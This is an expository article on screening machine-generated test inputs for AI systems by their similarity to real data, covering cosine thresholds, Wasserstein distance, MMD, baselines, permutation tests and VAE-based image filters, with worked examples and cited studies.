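# Filtering Generated Test Inputs by Their Similarity to a Reference Sample

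## How a similarity filter decides which tests to keep

A similarity filter selects test inputs for an AI system by comparing machine-generated inputs with a collection of real or trusted ones and keeping those that are similar enough. The inputs may be photographs for an image classifier, questions for a chatbot or whole conversations with a simulated customer. Language models and other programs now generate much of this material, and some of what they generate makes a poor test.

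Developers generate tests mainly because of cost and timing. A company about to launch a chatbot has no record of conversations with it. Its staff can write test questions by hand, but those questions will cover only the situations someone thought of, and a live trial exposes customers to the chatbot's faults. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank Nubank used simulated customers as a middle option between handwritten questions and a live trial. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes on average. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reports that simulated customers also save the expense of recruiting participants, but advises designers to treat the results as directional.

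Generated tests can be nonsense or carry the wrong expected answer. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had people judge the output of five image generators, one of which produced patches of photographic detail that depicted no object. The generators start from a picture with a known label, such as a 5 on a house-number plate, and alter it until the classifier makes a mistake, on the assumption that the picture still shows a 5. Among the recognisable house-number images, only 38% on average still showed the original digit, so the classifier may have been right about the rest.

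Generated text is often worded differently from what real users write. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote for a university chatbot in Warsaw with 322 questions from students. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8; for example, a student who wants the timetable types "Timetable?". In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated shoppers are more polite than human ones and ask more questions. Generators also repeat themselves. In *A Survey of Data Synthesis Approaches*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that a language model working from a few examples may return near copies of them.

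Faults like these can change what a developer concludes. When Seshadri and colleagues changed which model played the customer, the same shopping assistant's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. In Warsaw, the search method that did best on generated questions placed the right source among its first five results 90% of the time. On the 165 student questions that had a source, it did so only 53% of the time, or for about 87 questions, while a simpler and faster method on the same database did so for about 90. That gap is too small to call the simpler method better, but the slower method's extra waiting time brought no improvement.

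### The steps

Suppose a bank wants to test a customer-service chatbot. It has 1,000 real customer messages, and a language model has written 200 more as candidate tests.

The 1,000 messages are the reference sample, the set the bank will compare the candidates against. The bank wants to match the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the chatbot receives in actual use, including attacks. The sample only approximates that mix, sometimes badly. Kucia and Gawlik had no chat logs before launch, so they collected their 322 questions by surveying 89 students, and they suspect that people write even more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot. The bank would also be wise to withhold part of the sample from the generator, the model or procedure that produces the candidates, because a generator that had seen the messages used for comparison could score well by copying them. Alcobaça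 and colleagues split 8,000 real conversations into two halves, using one to configure their simulators and the other for comparison.

To compare the generated candidates with the reference sample, the filter converts each item into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or so, that represents a text or an image so that similar items get similar lists. The filter can treat each list as a point in space and measure the distances between points. Simpler features, such as word count or topic, can serve the same purpose.

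This step deserves some suspicion because the embedding determines what counts as similar. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real users of a chatbot on coding and writing tasks. When they embedded the conversations themselves, every simulator looked close to the real users, which they attributed to shared vocabulary and subject matter. When they instead embedded a language model's descriptions of how each user behaved (how they made requests, how much background they gave, their tone), all 24 simulators were far from the real users.

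With the points in place, the filter computes a score. One simple choice is the cosine similarity between a candidate y and the average x̄ of the reference embeddings:

s(y) = (y · x̄) / (‖y‖ ‖x̄‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter keeps y if s(y) is at least a threshold τ. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) used this rule with τ = 0.60 to choose synthetic examples for training a classifier of unsafe messages. A tester can pick such a threshold by hand or set it at a percentile of the scores that genuine inputs receive. The filter discards a candidate that scores below the threshold or returns it to the generator for revision. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) describes an automatic version in which the program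 keeps drawing new samples and accepts only those that score well.

### One message and a whole batch

The item-level score s(y) measures how typical one generated input is of the reference sample, while a set-level distance measures how far the whole batch lies from that sample. A batch can be close to the sample by one measure and far from it by the other.

Suppose 400 of the bank's real messages are about card delivery, 300 about unfamiliar charges, 200 about passwords and 100 about other things. All 200 generated messages are questions about where a card is, worded in ordinary language. Each one passes on its own, but the batch is a poor match for the real messages because card delivery makes up 100% of it instead of 40%. To match the real shares, 120 of the 200 messages would have to be about other topics.

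Another batch might contain 199 messages in the right proportions and one line of gibberish. The gibberish shifts the batch's average by only 1/200 of the distance between the gibberish and the average of the other messages, so comparing averages would barely reveal it. Even when a batch fails, a distance computed over the whole batch does not identify which message to discard, which is why Alaa and colleagues wanted measures that work sample by sample. A tester can run both kinds of check. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) looked for single records with implausible values, such as a salary out of range for someone with only primary education, and separately compared the generated and the given data column by column.

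The bank's first batch has high fidelity, meaning that the generated inputs resemble inputs in the reference sample, but low diversity, meaning that they cover little of the sample's variety. When a generator keeps producing the same few kinds of output, the problem is usually called mode collapse. Alaa and colleagues give the example of a model whose pictures all look like cats but include too many orange tabbies and too few calicos.

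Their own measures define both ideas precisely. For fidelity, the α-precision is the share of generated points inside the smallest region that holds a fraction α of the real points, say 90%. For diversity, the β-recall is the share of real points inside the smallest region that holds a fraction β of the generated points. A generator that copies the reference sample scores perfectly on both, so they add a third measure, for copying. However, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current metrics of fidelity and diversity are flawed.

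There are many ways to measure the distance between two sets. The crudest compares the averages of their points. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average pairwise similarities within and between two samples, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. Other measures compare how much of each set falls into each category. Mehri and colleagues sorted their behaviour descriptions into 500 clusters and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets have the same share in every cluster and grows as the shares become more different.

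Such a distance means little alone, because two groups of real people also differ. It is therefore compared with a real-to-real baseline, the spread of distances between random parts of the reference sample. Mehri and colleagues used a variant, matching each real conversation with one in which a different person pursued a similar goal. On coding tasks, the divergence between those two groups of people was 0.028, while the closest simulator's was 0.246. Kucia and Gawlik tested whether the gap in Warsaw merely reflected the small number of student questions by drawing random subsets of 165 generated questions. The topic mix of these subsets differed from that of the full generated set by about 0.016 bits, compared with 0.203 bits for the student questions.

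Simulated and real conversations can have similar average embeddings and still differ greatly. At Nubank, the cosine distance between the two averages was as low as 0.035. Yet only 22.4% of simulated customers used 50 words or fewer, compared with 89.0% of real customers, and experts who read unlabelled transcripts recognised 35 of 50 simulated ones as simulated.

Closeness does not make a test informative either. Alcobaça and colleagues also had a plainly prompted language model play the customer, and by average embedding its conversations were about as close to real ones as those from their main simulator. The main simulator was closer for two of four chatbot versions, the plain one was closer for another, and they tied on the fourth. But when the team scored the four versions, the one that did best with real customers came first with the main simulator and last with the plain one. With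 only four versions, the ranking is weak evidence for the main simulator, but it shows that two batches of tests at about the same distance from real conversations can lead a developer to opposite choices.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A filter makes a false acceptance when it keeps an invalid test input, and a false rejection when it discards a valid one. A test input is valid if the system should be able to handle it and the expected answer is right. Riccio and Tonella use human judgement for the first condition, which an image meets if a person can confidently give it a label from the system's domain. They distinguish validity from realism. For a classifier of animals, a heavily retouched picture of a dog may look absurd but still be recognisable as an animal, while a flawless photograph of a car is not a valid test.

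False acceptances, where the filter keeps invalid tests, distort the results. A tester may spend time investigating a failure only to find that the question was garbled. If nobody investigates, developers may change the system to correct an answer that was already right. False rejections are harder to notice because few people read the discarded tests, and one of those tests might have exposed a fault.

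Riccio and Tonella compared automatic validators with pairs of human judges and counted both kinds of error. In the worst case, a validator rejected 65 of the 75 handwritten digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not. The generator that produced these digits often left the background not quite black. Over the whole study, though, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time. On house-number images, the two human judges agreed with each other only 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the generator, and the researchers left the disputed images out.

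A stricter threshold lets through fewer unrealistic tests but rejects more realistic ones. If the bank sets the threshold so that 95% of its 1,000 genuine messages pass, the filter rejects the 50 most unusual ones, along with any generated message that is just as unusual.

### Neighbouring filters

Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. Chang and colleagues describe a method that measures how much the text of new instructions overlaps with those already in the pool, and discards new ones that overlap too much. The bank could sensibly use this method as well, and it would have removed some of the 200 messages about cards.

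A filter for harmful content removes messages based on what they contain, regardless of how typical they are. It would exclude threats and attempted frauds from the bank's candidates, even though real users send such messages and the chatbot has to withstand them.

Filters on attack success keep the prompts that made the tested system misbehave. *ExecVerify* (2026) similarly used failure to select training data. A model attempted each of 393,000 problems about the behaviour of computer programs ten times, and the filter kept the 119,358 problems that the model solved at most three times. This step did not depend on how similar the problems were to those that programmers actually encounter.

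Other filters check meaning and expected answers directly. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model rewrite 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, such as adding misspellings or irrelevant sentences. Automatic checks then tested whether each rewrite kept the original quantities and meaning or, for one family of deliberately unanswerable questions, whether it had no answer. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. These filters need no reference sample, and they address wrong answer keys, which a comparison of embeddings can easily miss.

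### Realistic inputs and unseen failures

Testers want inputs that real users might send, but they also want to find failures nobody has seen. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) combined these goals in a single formula, and the tension between them pushed some generated images out of the real distribution. According to the paper, no automatic rule could remove these images because the real distribution can't be specified logically, so people sorted them. *Inputs from Hell* (2018) deliberately favored unusual inputs and used common samples of program input to generate uncommon ones.

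The two aims do not always conflict. In Warsaw, no page could answer 157 of the 322 student questions, because they depended on live data or personal circumstances or were too vague. The generator produced no such questions because it worked from the pages. The realistic inputs therefore tested something new, namely whether the chatbot could decline to answer.

Messages that are real but rare are harder to filter correctly. One of the bank's 1,000 messages may come from a customer who reports, half in Spanish and without punctuation, that a relative has taken the card and is using it right now. The chatbot has to handle this message correctly, but its embedding is probably far from the average. If the generator produced a similar message, a threshold strict enough to exclude gibberish might well discard it too.

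## Wasserstein distance with a percentile threshold: a worked filter

Each of the bank's 200 questions about card delivery passes on its own, but as a batch they match the real messages poorly. The filter catches such a batch by measuring its Wasserstein distance from the real messages, and it uses those messages to set the limit.

### Computing the distance

Picture every generated item as a small heap of earth and every reference item as a hole, with just enough earth to fill all the holes. A transport plan lists how much earth goes from each heap to each hole. Its cost is the amount moved times the distance, added up over all the moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

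W(X, Y) = min Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here πᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from generated item xᵢ to reference item yⱼ, and d is the distance between them. Each of the n generated items sends out 1/n in total, and each of the m reference items receives 1/m.

When every item is a single number, such as a message's length in words, sorting both sets and matching them in order, smallest with smallest and so on up, gives the pairing with the smallest average difference. Take the reference {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and a shifted set {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Every pair differs by 1, so the distance is 1.0. For a collapsed set {3, 3, 3, 3, 3}, the differences are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. For sets of unequal size, *Hypothesis Test and Confidence Analysis with Wasserstein Distance on General Dimension* (Imaizumi, Ota and Hamaguchi, 2019) gives the general formula, ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(s) − G⁻¹(s)| ds, which averages the gap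 between the two sets over all percentiles.

So a generator that makes every message one word too long gets nearly the same score as one that produces messages of only a single length. A tester can't tell from the distance alone which fault a batch has, and must measure fidelity and diversity separately to find out. The order-2 variant squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. This gives long moves more weight, which separates the two sets somewhat. The shifted set stays at 1.0, while the collapsed set rises to 1.41.

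Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no transport plan. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar items and a low value to dissimilar ones, and combines three averages:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The first average covers pairs of generated items, the second covers pairs of reference items and the third covers mixed pairs. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. A usual choice of kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²), in which the width σ determines how close two items must be to count as similar. Here is how the measures rate the two example sets:

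| Distance from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | Shifted {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | Collapsed {3, 3, 3, 3, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| MMD, σ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| MMD, σ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With a narrow kernel, the collapsed set scores much worse than the other set. With a wide kernel, MMD reacts mostly to the difference in averages, and the collapsed set looks almost perfect because its average is exactly right. A tester who uses MMD therefore has to choose σ carefully or try several values.

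*Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (Maillard and Saumard, 2026) defines a family of distances that includes both the Wasserstein distance and MMD. Each distance uses a collection of functions and equals the largest difference between any one function's averages over the two sets. For the Wasserstein distance, the collection contains every function whose slope never exceeds 1. For MMD, it contains only smoother functions that the kernel defines. The smaller collection leaves less room for chance differences, so MMD is often preferable when batches are small and the embedding has many dimensions. The Wasserstein distance has the advantage of staying in the units of the embedding and growing as an outlier moves further away, whereas MMD with a Gaussian kernel barely changes once the outlier is very distant.

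Exact transport is slow for large batches. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, say the running time grows with the cube of the number of items, so ten times as many items take about a thousand times as long. They use the sliced Wasserstein distance instead, which projects all the points onto a random line, computes the simpler one-dimensional distance, repeats this for many lines and averages the results. Their comparison of 600 images took about ten seconds. Slicing changes the scale because a random line captures only part of any difference, so a sliced distance is meaningful only in comparison with other sliced distances. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, a shift of length 1 appears on an average line as a shift of about 0.025.

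Entropy regularisation, which most people know by the name of the Sinkhorn algorithm, is the other shortcut. It adds a penalty to the transport cost:

min Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)² + ε Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ (log πᵢⱼ − 1)

The penalty favours plans that spread each item's earth over many holes. The algorithm finds such plans quickly by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table π until all the totals fit. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* to select synthetic images for training, and one round over 200,000 candidates took less than a minute. The penalty also blurs the plan, which moves some earth even when a set is compared with itself. A larger ε speeds up the computation but increases the blur, so every distance in the filter needs the same ε.

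### Setting the limit

The tester needs the real-to-real baseline to set the limit. Suppose someone draws two batches of two numbers from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} that share no numbers. There are 15 ways to do this, and the distances run from 1.0 to 3.0, with an average of 1.6. None is zero, although both batches always come from the same five numbers.

The bank can measure this spread on its 1,000 real messages and set the limit from it:

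1. Draw two random batches of 200 real messages, with no message in both, and compute the distance between them.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times. The resulting distances are the real-to-real baseline.
3. Sort them and take the 950th as the limit. This is the 95th percentile.
4. Draw 200 real messages once more, compute their distance from the 200 generated ones, and accept the generated batch if the distance is below the limit.

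Step 4 must use the same embedding, type of distance and batch sizes as step 1. The result also depends slightly on which 200 real messages the bank draws at the end. The bank can average the distance over several draws, but then it must average in the baseline too, because averages vary less than single distances.

The two batches need to be separate because overlap would make the baseline distances too small and the limit too strict. If the bank drew two batches of 200 independently from its 1,000 messages, they would share about 40, and those 40 could be matched with themselves at zero distance. Drawing with replacement causes a related problem. The standard bootstrap estimates the spread of a statistic by drawing as many items as the sample holds, with replacement. *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces* (Sommerfeld and Munk, 2016) shows that this gives the wrong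 spread for the Wasserstein distance. The distance can't go below zero, so near the point where two distributions are equal it behaves like the absolute value function, which has a kink at 0. Drawing much smaller samples avoids the problem.

Repeating the draw 1,000 times doesn't add information either. The bank's 1,000 messages are only enough for five separate batches of 200, so every pair in the baseline reuses the same messages. If they all come from March, the limit reflects how much messages vary within March, and a batch of good December messages might fail.

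The filter is designed to reject about 5% of genuine batches. A team that screens 20 faultless batches should expect to have one rejected on average, and has a 64% chance of having at least one rejected. The filter can also accept flawed batches, which becomes more likely if the team regenerates after each failure. If a flawed generator's batches pass one time in five, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 67%, and the team would then be using a batch that passed mostly by luck. The team could guard against this by recording every attempt, or by testing the accepted batch again on real messages it has not used yet.

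### What acceptance means

A permutation test makes the same kind of decision without a separate baseline. The tester pools the generated and real items, shuffles them, splits them into two batches of the original sizes and computes the distance between the batches. After repeating this many times, the tester rejects the generated batch if the p-value, the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the original distance, is at most 5%.

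The example sets are small enough to check all 252 ways of dealing the ten pooled items into two batches of five. For the shifted set, every deal gives a distance of at least 1.0, so the p-value is 1 and there is no evidence of any difference. For the collapsed set, 52 of the 252 deals reach its distance of 1.2, a p-value of 21%. The test therefore accepts both sets, even though the collapsed set consists of a single number. If we double both sets, so that the reference has two of each number and the collapsed set has ten 3s, the distance is still 1.2, but only 1,980 of 184,756 deals reach it, about 1.1%, and the test rejects the batch. Five items were too few to show the fault. Accepting a batch means only that this amount of data does not reveal a difference.

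The baseline is more convenient if the bank screens many batches of the same size, since it can compute the limit once and reuse it. The permutation test is better suited to a small reference sample. With only 200 real messages, the baseline could compare at most 100 with 100, while the permutation test can use all 200.

Sommerfeld and Munk tried a Wasserstein test on real and synthetic fingerprints, which are a good analogue of generated test inputs because, they note, even experts fail to recognise the best synthetic ones as artificial. They took 110 prints of each kind and located the points where a ridge ends or forks. They recorded the distance and the difference in direction between pairs of these points, for 1,917 real and 1,437 synthetic pairs. The p-value was zero to the printed precision. When they shifted both sets to the same average it was 0.0004, and when they also gave them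 the same spread it was 0.025, so a 5% limit would have rejected the synthetic prints each time. The crossmatch test, another published method, did not detect the difference in the raw measurements, with a p-value of 0.30. The transport plan also showed that too many pairs of points in the synthetic prints ran in similar directions, which is more useful for repairing the generator than a rejection alone.

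They chose the pairs so that no point appeared in more than one pair, because the test assumes independent items. The bank faces the same issue if its 1,000 messages come from 300 conversations. Five messages from one customer carry less information than five messages from five customers, so it would be safer to sample whole conversations or one message from each.

With very large batches, the test has the opposite problem and rejects generators for differences too small to matter. Real data fail in the same way. Sommerfeld and Munk studied gut bacteria in twelve stool samples, four from each of three people, and noted that two samples taken from one person at different times will typically be statistically different. The more useful question was whether these differences were smaller than those between people, and they were. Their method gives a confidence interval for a distance already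 known to be nonzero. The bank could similarly compare the generated batch's distance with the distance between, say, its March and June messages. That baseline is more generous than one based on random halves of a single month, and for a large batch it is probably fairer.

### Ratios and item-level limits

Some researchers report a ratio instead of a percentile. Zhu and colleagues were studying methods that claim to detect whether a model saw a particular image in training. The benchmarks for these methods contrasted training images with other images, and the researchers suspected that the two groups differed in ways that had nothing to do with training. Their measure, WiRED, divides the distance between the groups by a distance within one of them:

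WiRED = SWD(S₁₁, S₂′) / SWD(S₁₁, S₁₂)

SWD is the sliced Wasserstein distance, S₁₁ and S₁₂ are separate random parts of the first group, and S₂′ is a part of the second group with the same size. A ratio near 1 means the two groups differ about as much as two parts of the same group do. The ratio was 2.10 for photographs from before 2014 against photographs from after 2024. It was 3.00 for web images against pictures that the image generator DALL-E made from the same captions. It stayed between 0.94 and 1.25 for seven random splits of single datasets.

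Zhu and colleagues compute the ratio in two embeddings, one for what a picture shows and one for its fine texture, and keep the larger value. For the DALL-E pictures, a classifier given only object counts would correctly rank a real and a generated picture 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier given ten texture measurements would do so 99.6% of the time. A filter with only the first kind of embedding would therefore have had little basis for rejecting the generated pictures.

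The ratio is easy to read but doesn't give an error rate. Two of the seven random splits scored above 1.2 (1.22 and 1.25), so a tester using 1.2 as the limit would have rejected them. Some of the excess may reflect real differences, since the researchers think that removing duplicates left some of the datasets slightly imbalanced. But the denominator is a single random distance, and the ratio is large when that distance happens to be small. Using a percentile of many such distances avoids this problem but takes more computation. A tester who wants to keep the ratio and also have an error rate can compute the ratio for many random splits and use the 95th percentile as the limit.

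Percentile thresholds also work for single items, where they can exclude unusual messages or catch items that are too similar to each other. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) built POLLUX, a benchmark for language models in Russian, and removed repeated prompts from real chatbot sessions with a textual-similarity limit of 95 out of 100. That 95 is a fixed score, not a percentile. To set a percentile threshold instead, a tester would measure how similar each genuine prompt is to its closest neighbour among the other genuine prompts, take the 95th percentile of those similarities, and discard generated prompts that resemble one another more than that. The limit would rise automatically where people naturally write short, formulaic requests, as the students in Warsaw did.

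Martynov and colleagues also had language models write 78,000 instructions as training material for automatic graders. Removing duplicates and anything more than 5% non-Russian left 26,000, but these were still longer and less original than the instructions human experts had written.

### Batch size and dimension

Chance distances shrink as batches grow, so the baseline comparisons must use the same batch sizes as the screening comparison. In the example above, random pairs from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} lay 1.6 apart on average, while single numbers lie 2.0 apart. When items fall into a fixed number of categories, Sommerfeld and Munk's results show that the order-1 distance between samples of n and m items from the same source shrinks in proportion to √((n + m) / nm). This factor is 1/10 for two batches of 200 and 1/5 for two batches of 50. If the bank built its baseline from batches of 50 and then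 screened batches of 200, its limit would be twice as high as it should be, and faulty batches would pass. In the reverse case, the filter would reject many genuine batches. The two batches in a comparison can differ in size if the baseline uses the same two sizes. For example, comparing a batch of 200 with the 800 remaining messages needs a limit from other comparisons of 200 with 800.

The formula also implies that this filter is hard to use with little real data. A tester screening red-team prompts (messages written to make a model misbehave) might have only 40 recorded attacks to compare them with. The baseline must then come from comparing 20 attacks with the other 20, which makes chance distances about 3.2 times as large as with batches of 200. The filter would therefore detect only large differences between the generated prompts and the recorded attacks.

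Long embeddings make matters worse. If n points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube, the gap between neighbours is about n^(−1/d) of the cube's width. Two random batches of n points can't lie much closer together than that, because each point in one has to travel to a point in the other. In one dimension the gap shrinks quickly as n grows, but in 1,000 dimensions it hardly shrinks at all, from 0.995 of the width for 200 points to 0.988 for 200,000. Large genuine batches therefore lie almost as far apart as tiny ones. The baseline rises accordingly, so the filter still rejects only 5% of genuine batches, but a real fault adds little to a distance that is already large.

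That is the worst case, in which the points fill the whole space. Embeddings of real messages usually lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, because most combinations of 1,000 numbers don't correspond to any message. The factor then depends on the dimension of that surface. If it is 10, the factor drops from 0.59 with 200 items to 0.30 with 200,000. This is still slow, since halving the error takes about a thousand times more data.

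The theory is also harder, because for continuous data in two or more dimensions, Imaizumi and colleagues explain, nobody has a usable formula for how the distance varies by chance, even in very large samples. They approximate the variation by simulation, using a neural network in place of the functions of limited slope, and reject when the distance exceeds the chosen percentile, as the bank does. Sommerfeld and Munk avoid this problem by working with finitely many categories, where the rate at which chance error falls no longer depends on the dimension. A tester could do the same by sorting embeddings into clusters, as Mehri and colleagues did with their 500, and computing transport between the cluster centres, but this would hide any difference within a cluster. Reducing the embedding to a few dozen dimensions also helps, as does switching to MMD, whose chance error falls with the square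 root of the batch size in any dimension, although MMD can also lose the power to detect a difference when there are many dimensions.

### Dividing the distance among items

When a batch fails, the tester would like to repair it by dropping the items responsible. The transport problem supplies a way to find them, because it has a second form. Suppose a haulage firm charges a price fᵢ for collecting a unit of earth at heap i and gⱼ for delivering one to hole j, and no pair of prices may exceed the cost of the direct trip:

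W(X, Y) = max (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/m) Σⱼ gⱼ, subject to fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The most the firm can earn under this rule is exactly the cost of the cheapest plan. The price fᵢ is therefore the rate at which the total cost rises when heap i gets heavier. The weights of all the items must still add up to 1, however, so any weight that item i gains must come from the others. Qiao and colleagues accordingly subtract the average price of the other items:

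Sᵢ = fᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ

If the tester drops item i and shares its weight among the rest, the distance changes by about −Sᵢ/n. Dropping an item with a positive score should therefore bring the batch closer to the reference.

In the shifted set {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, all the mass has to move towards smaller numbers, so the dual potentials equal the numbers, and the scores are −2.5, −1.25, 0, 1.25 and 2.5. Dropping the 6 should lower the distance by 2.5/5, from 1.0 to 0.5, and a direct calculation for {2, 3, 4, 5} gives exactly 0.5. The 5 also had a positive score, but dropping it as well raises the distance slightly, to 0.53, because {2, 3, 4} is now too narrow. The scores hold only for small changes in the weights, so it is safer to drop one item, or a few, and then recompute the scores.

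There can also be several equally good sets of prices, especially when both batches are the same size. Adding weight to an item and removing weight from it can then have effects of different sizes, as Sommerfeld and Munk's derivative formula implies, and the exact score depends on which prices the computer finds. The Sinkhorn version avoids this ambiguity because its penalty leaves only one solution, apart from a constant that cancels out in Sᵢ.

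In the collapsed set every item affects the distance equally, so every score is 0 and dropping items won't help. The bank's 200 card-delivery questions are nearly in this position, because deleting some of them can't produce a question about passwords. If 40 of the 200 were about other topics, the 160 card questions would tend to have positive scores and the others negative ones, and dropping card questions would bring the mix closer to the real one. But a card question with a positive score might still be a good question, of a kind the batch has too many of, and the choice of which ones to drop would be close to arbitrary.

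A single item, such as a line of gibberish, can also score badly in a batch that passes. The bank should therefore read the worst-scoring items even when it accepts the batch.

After dropping items, the bank can't rely on the same test to assess the rest, because it chose them for their closeness to the reference messages. It needs to compare them with real messages that weren't used in the scoring. The reference sample also has to cover the customers the bank cares about. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, repeated selection towards a partial reference eventually removes all variety.

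### Human and generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, applied this kind of distance to text. They took 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and had a small language model write new ones by two methods. In one, the model continued a human biography from its first 5 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, it received three complete biographies as examples and wrote a new one. They embedded the texts with a second model and computed the Sinkhorn version of the order-2 distance.

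Proskurina and colleagues used the distance to choose settings for the generator, so they set no threshold and did not accept or reject batches. Temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, mattered most. Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave the smallest distances and 1.2 gave larger ones, while the length of the human-written opening made little difference. At low temperatures, the generated texts had a noticeably poorer vocabulary than the human texts. They chose a temperature of 0.9 and an opening of 30 tokens as the best compromise between closeness to human text and variety of words.

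They also compared how far model and human continuations stray from their openings. They measured the distance between the model's continuations and the openings, then subtracted the same distance for the human continuations. The result was mostly negative, which means that the model usually stayed closer to the opening than people did. Without the human baseline, a short distance from the opening might have seemed desirable.

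The method with three examples gave consistently larger distances than the continuations, although its vocabulary at 0.9 was about as varied as that of the human texts. The comparison slightly favors the continuations, because a 30-token opening already contains much of what a biography is about and makes up nearly half of the finished text on average. A tester who generates inputs by completing real ones will probably see the same advantage, which does not necessarily mean that the generated text is realistic.

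Even at the chosen setting, generated biographies that were close to human ones in the embedding weren't necessarily a good substitute for them. The researchers trained the model on the generated biographies and measured how differently it recognised the professions of men and women. The gap was 13.2 percentage points after training on human biographies, 15.8 after one further round on generated ones, and 19.4 after five rounds, each on text from the latest version of the model.

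## Image-classifier tests screened by a model of the training data

A Wasserstein filter needs a whole batch. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers who tested image classifiers developed filters that evaluate one image at a time. They trained a second model on the classifier's training data and discarded any generated test that this model assigned a low probability.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used the training set as the reference sample and took the item-level score from a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The score comes from four steps:

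1. The encoder turns the image x into an average and a spread for each number in the code.
2. The program draws a code at random from those distributions.
3. The decoder gives an expected value μ and a spread σ for every pixel.
4. The program computes how probable the original pixels are under those values. This is the reconstruction probability.

If each pixel follows a bell curve, the logarithm of the score is, apart from a constant,

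log p(x) = −Σₖ [(xₖ − μₖ)² / 2σₖ² + log σₖ]

The first term penalises pixels that the decoder got wrong, and the second penalises a wide predicted spread, which would reduce the first penalty. A VAE trained on handwritten digits has only learned to rebuild digits, so it usually rebuilds a picture of a shoe badly and gives it a low score.

To set the cut-off, Dola and colleagues needed images that were certainly foreign. For classifiers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they chose FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they chose CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles. They tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

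F = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of rejected images that are foreign, and recall (R) is the share of foreign images that the filter rejects. The best F-measure was 0.99 for handwritten digits and 0.94 for house numbers. At those cut-offs, the filter wrongly rejected 0.3% of genuine handwritten digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing images. For house numbers, it wrongly rejected 2.4% of genuine images and accepted 6.19% of foreign ones.

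### How much the filter rejected

Dola and colleagues applied the filter to three generators, all of which look for images that fool a classifier and activate many of its neurons. DeepXplore changes the lighting of an image or adds patches to it until several classifiers disagree. DLFuzz adds faint noise aimed at a single classifier. DeepConcolic adapts symbolic execution, a technique that finds inputs that make a program follow a chosen path.

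Across eight classifiers, the filter rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, but the rate varied widely, even for a single generator. It rejected every test from DeepConcolic. When DeepXplore added patches to handwritten digits, the filter rejected over 90% of the tests with one kind of patch and under 1% with another. When DeepXplore changed the lighting, the rate was 94% for one digit classifier, 63% for a second and under 1% for the other two. The filter rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three digit classifiers, under 1% for the fourth, and 9% to 20% for house numbers.

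The rejected tests could also make a test set look more thorough than it was. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates beyond a set level. Testers use it much as programmers use the share of code that their tests run. In one example, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests covered 36 of a classifier's 52 neurons (69.2%), and adding 100 rejected tests raised this to 42 (80.8%). A tester who selects for coverage would therefore have a reason to keep the rejected images.

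That is one of the more extreme examples. On the same classifier, DLFuzz's rejected tests added no coverage. On house numbers, the rejected tests from DeepXplore and DLFuzz raised neuron coverage by at most 0.6 percentage points. Dola and colleagues report that, across four coverage measures, rejected tests did at least as well as accepted ones in 72% of comparisons, but a third of those comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests.

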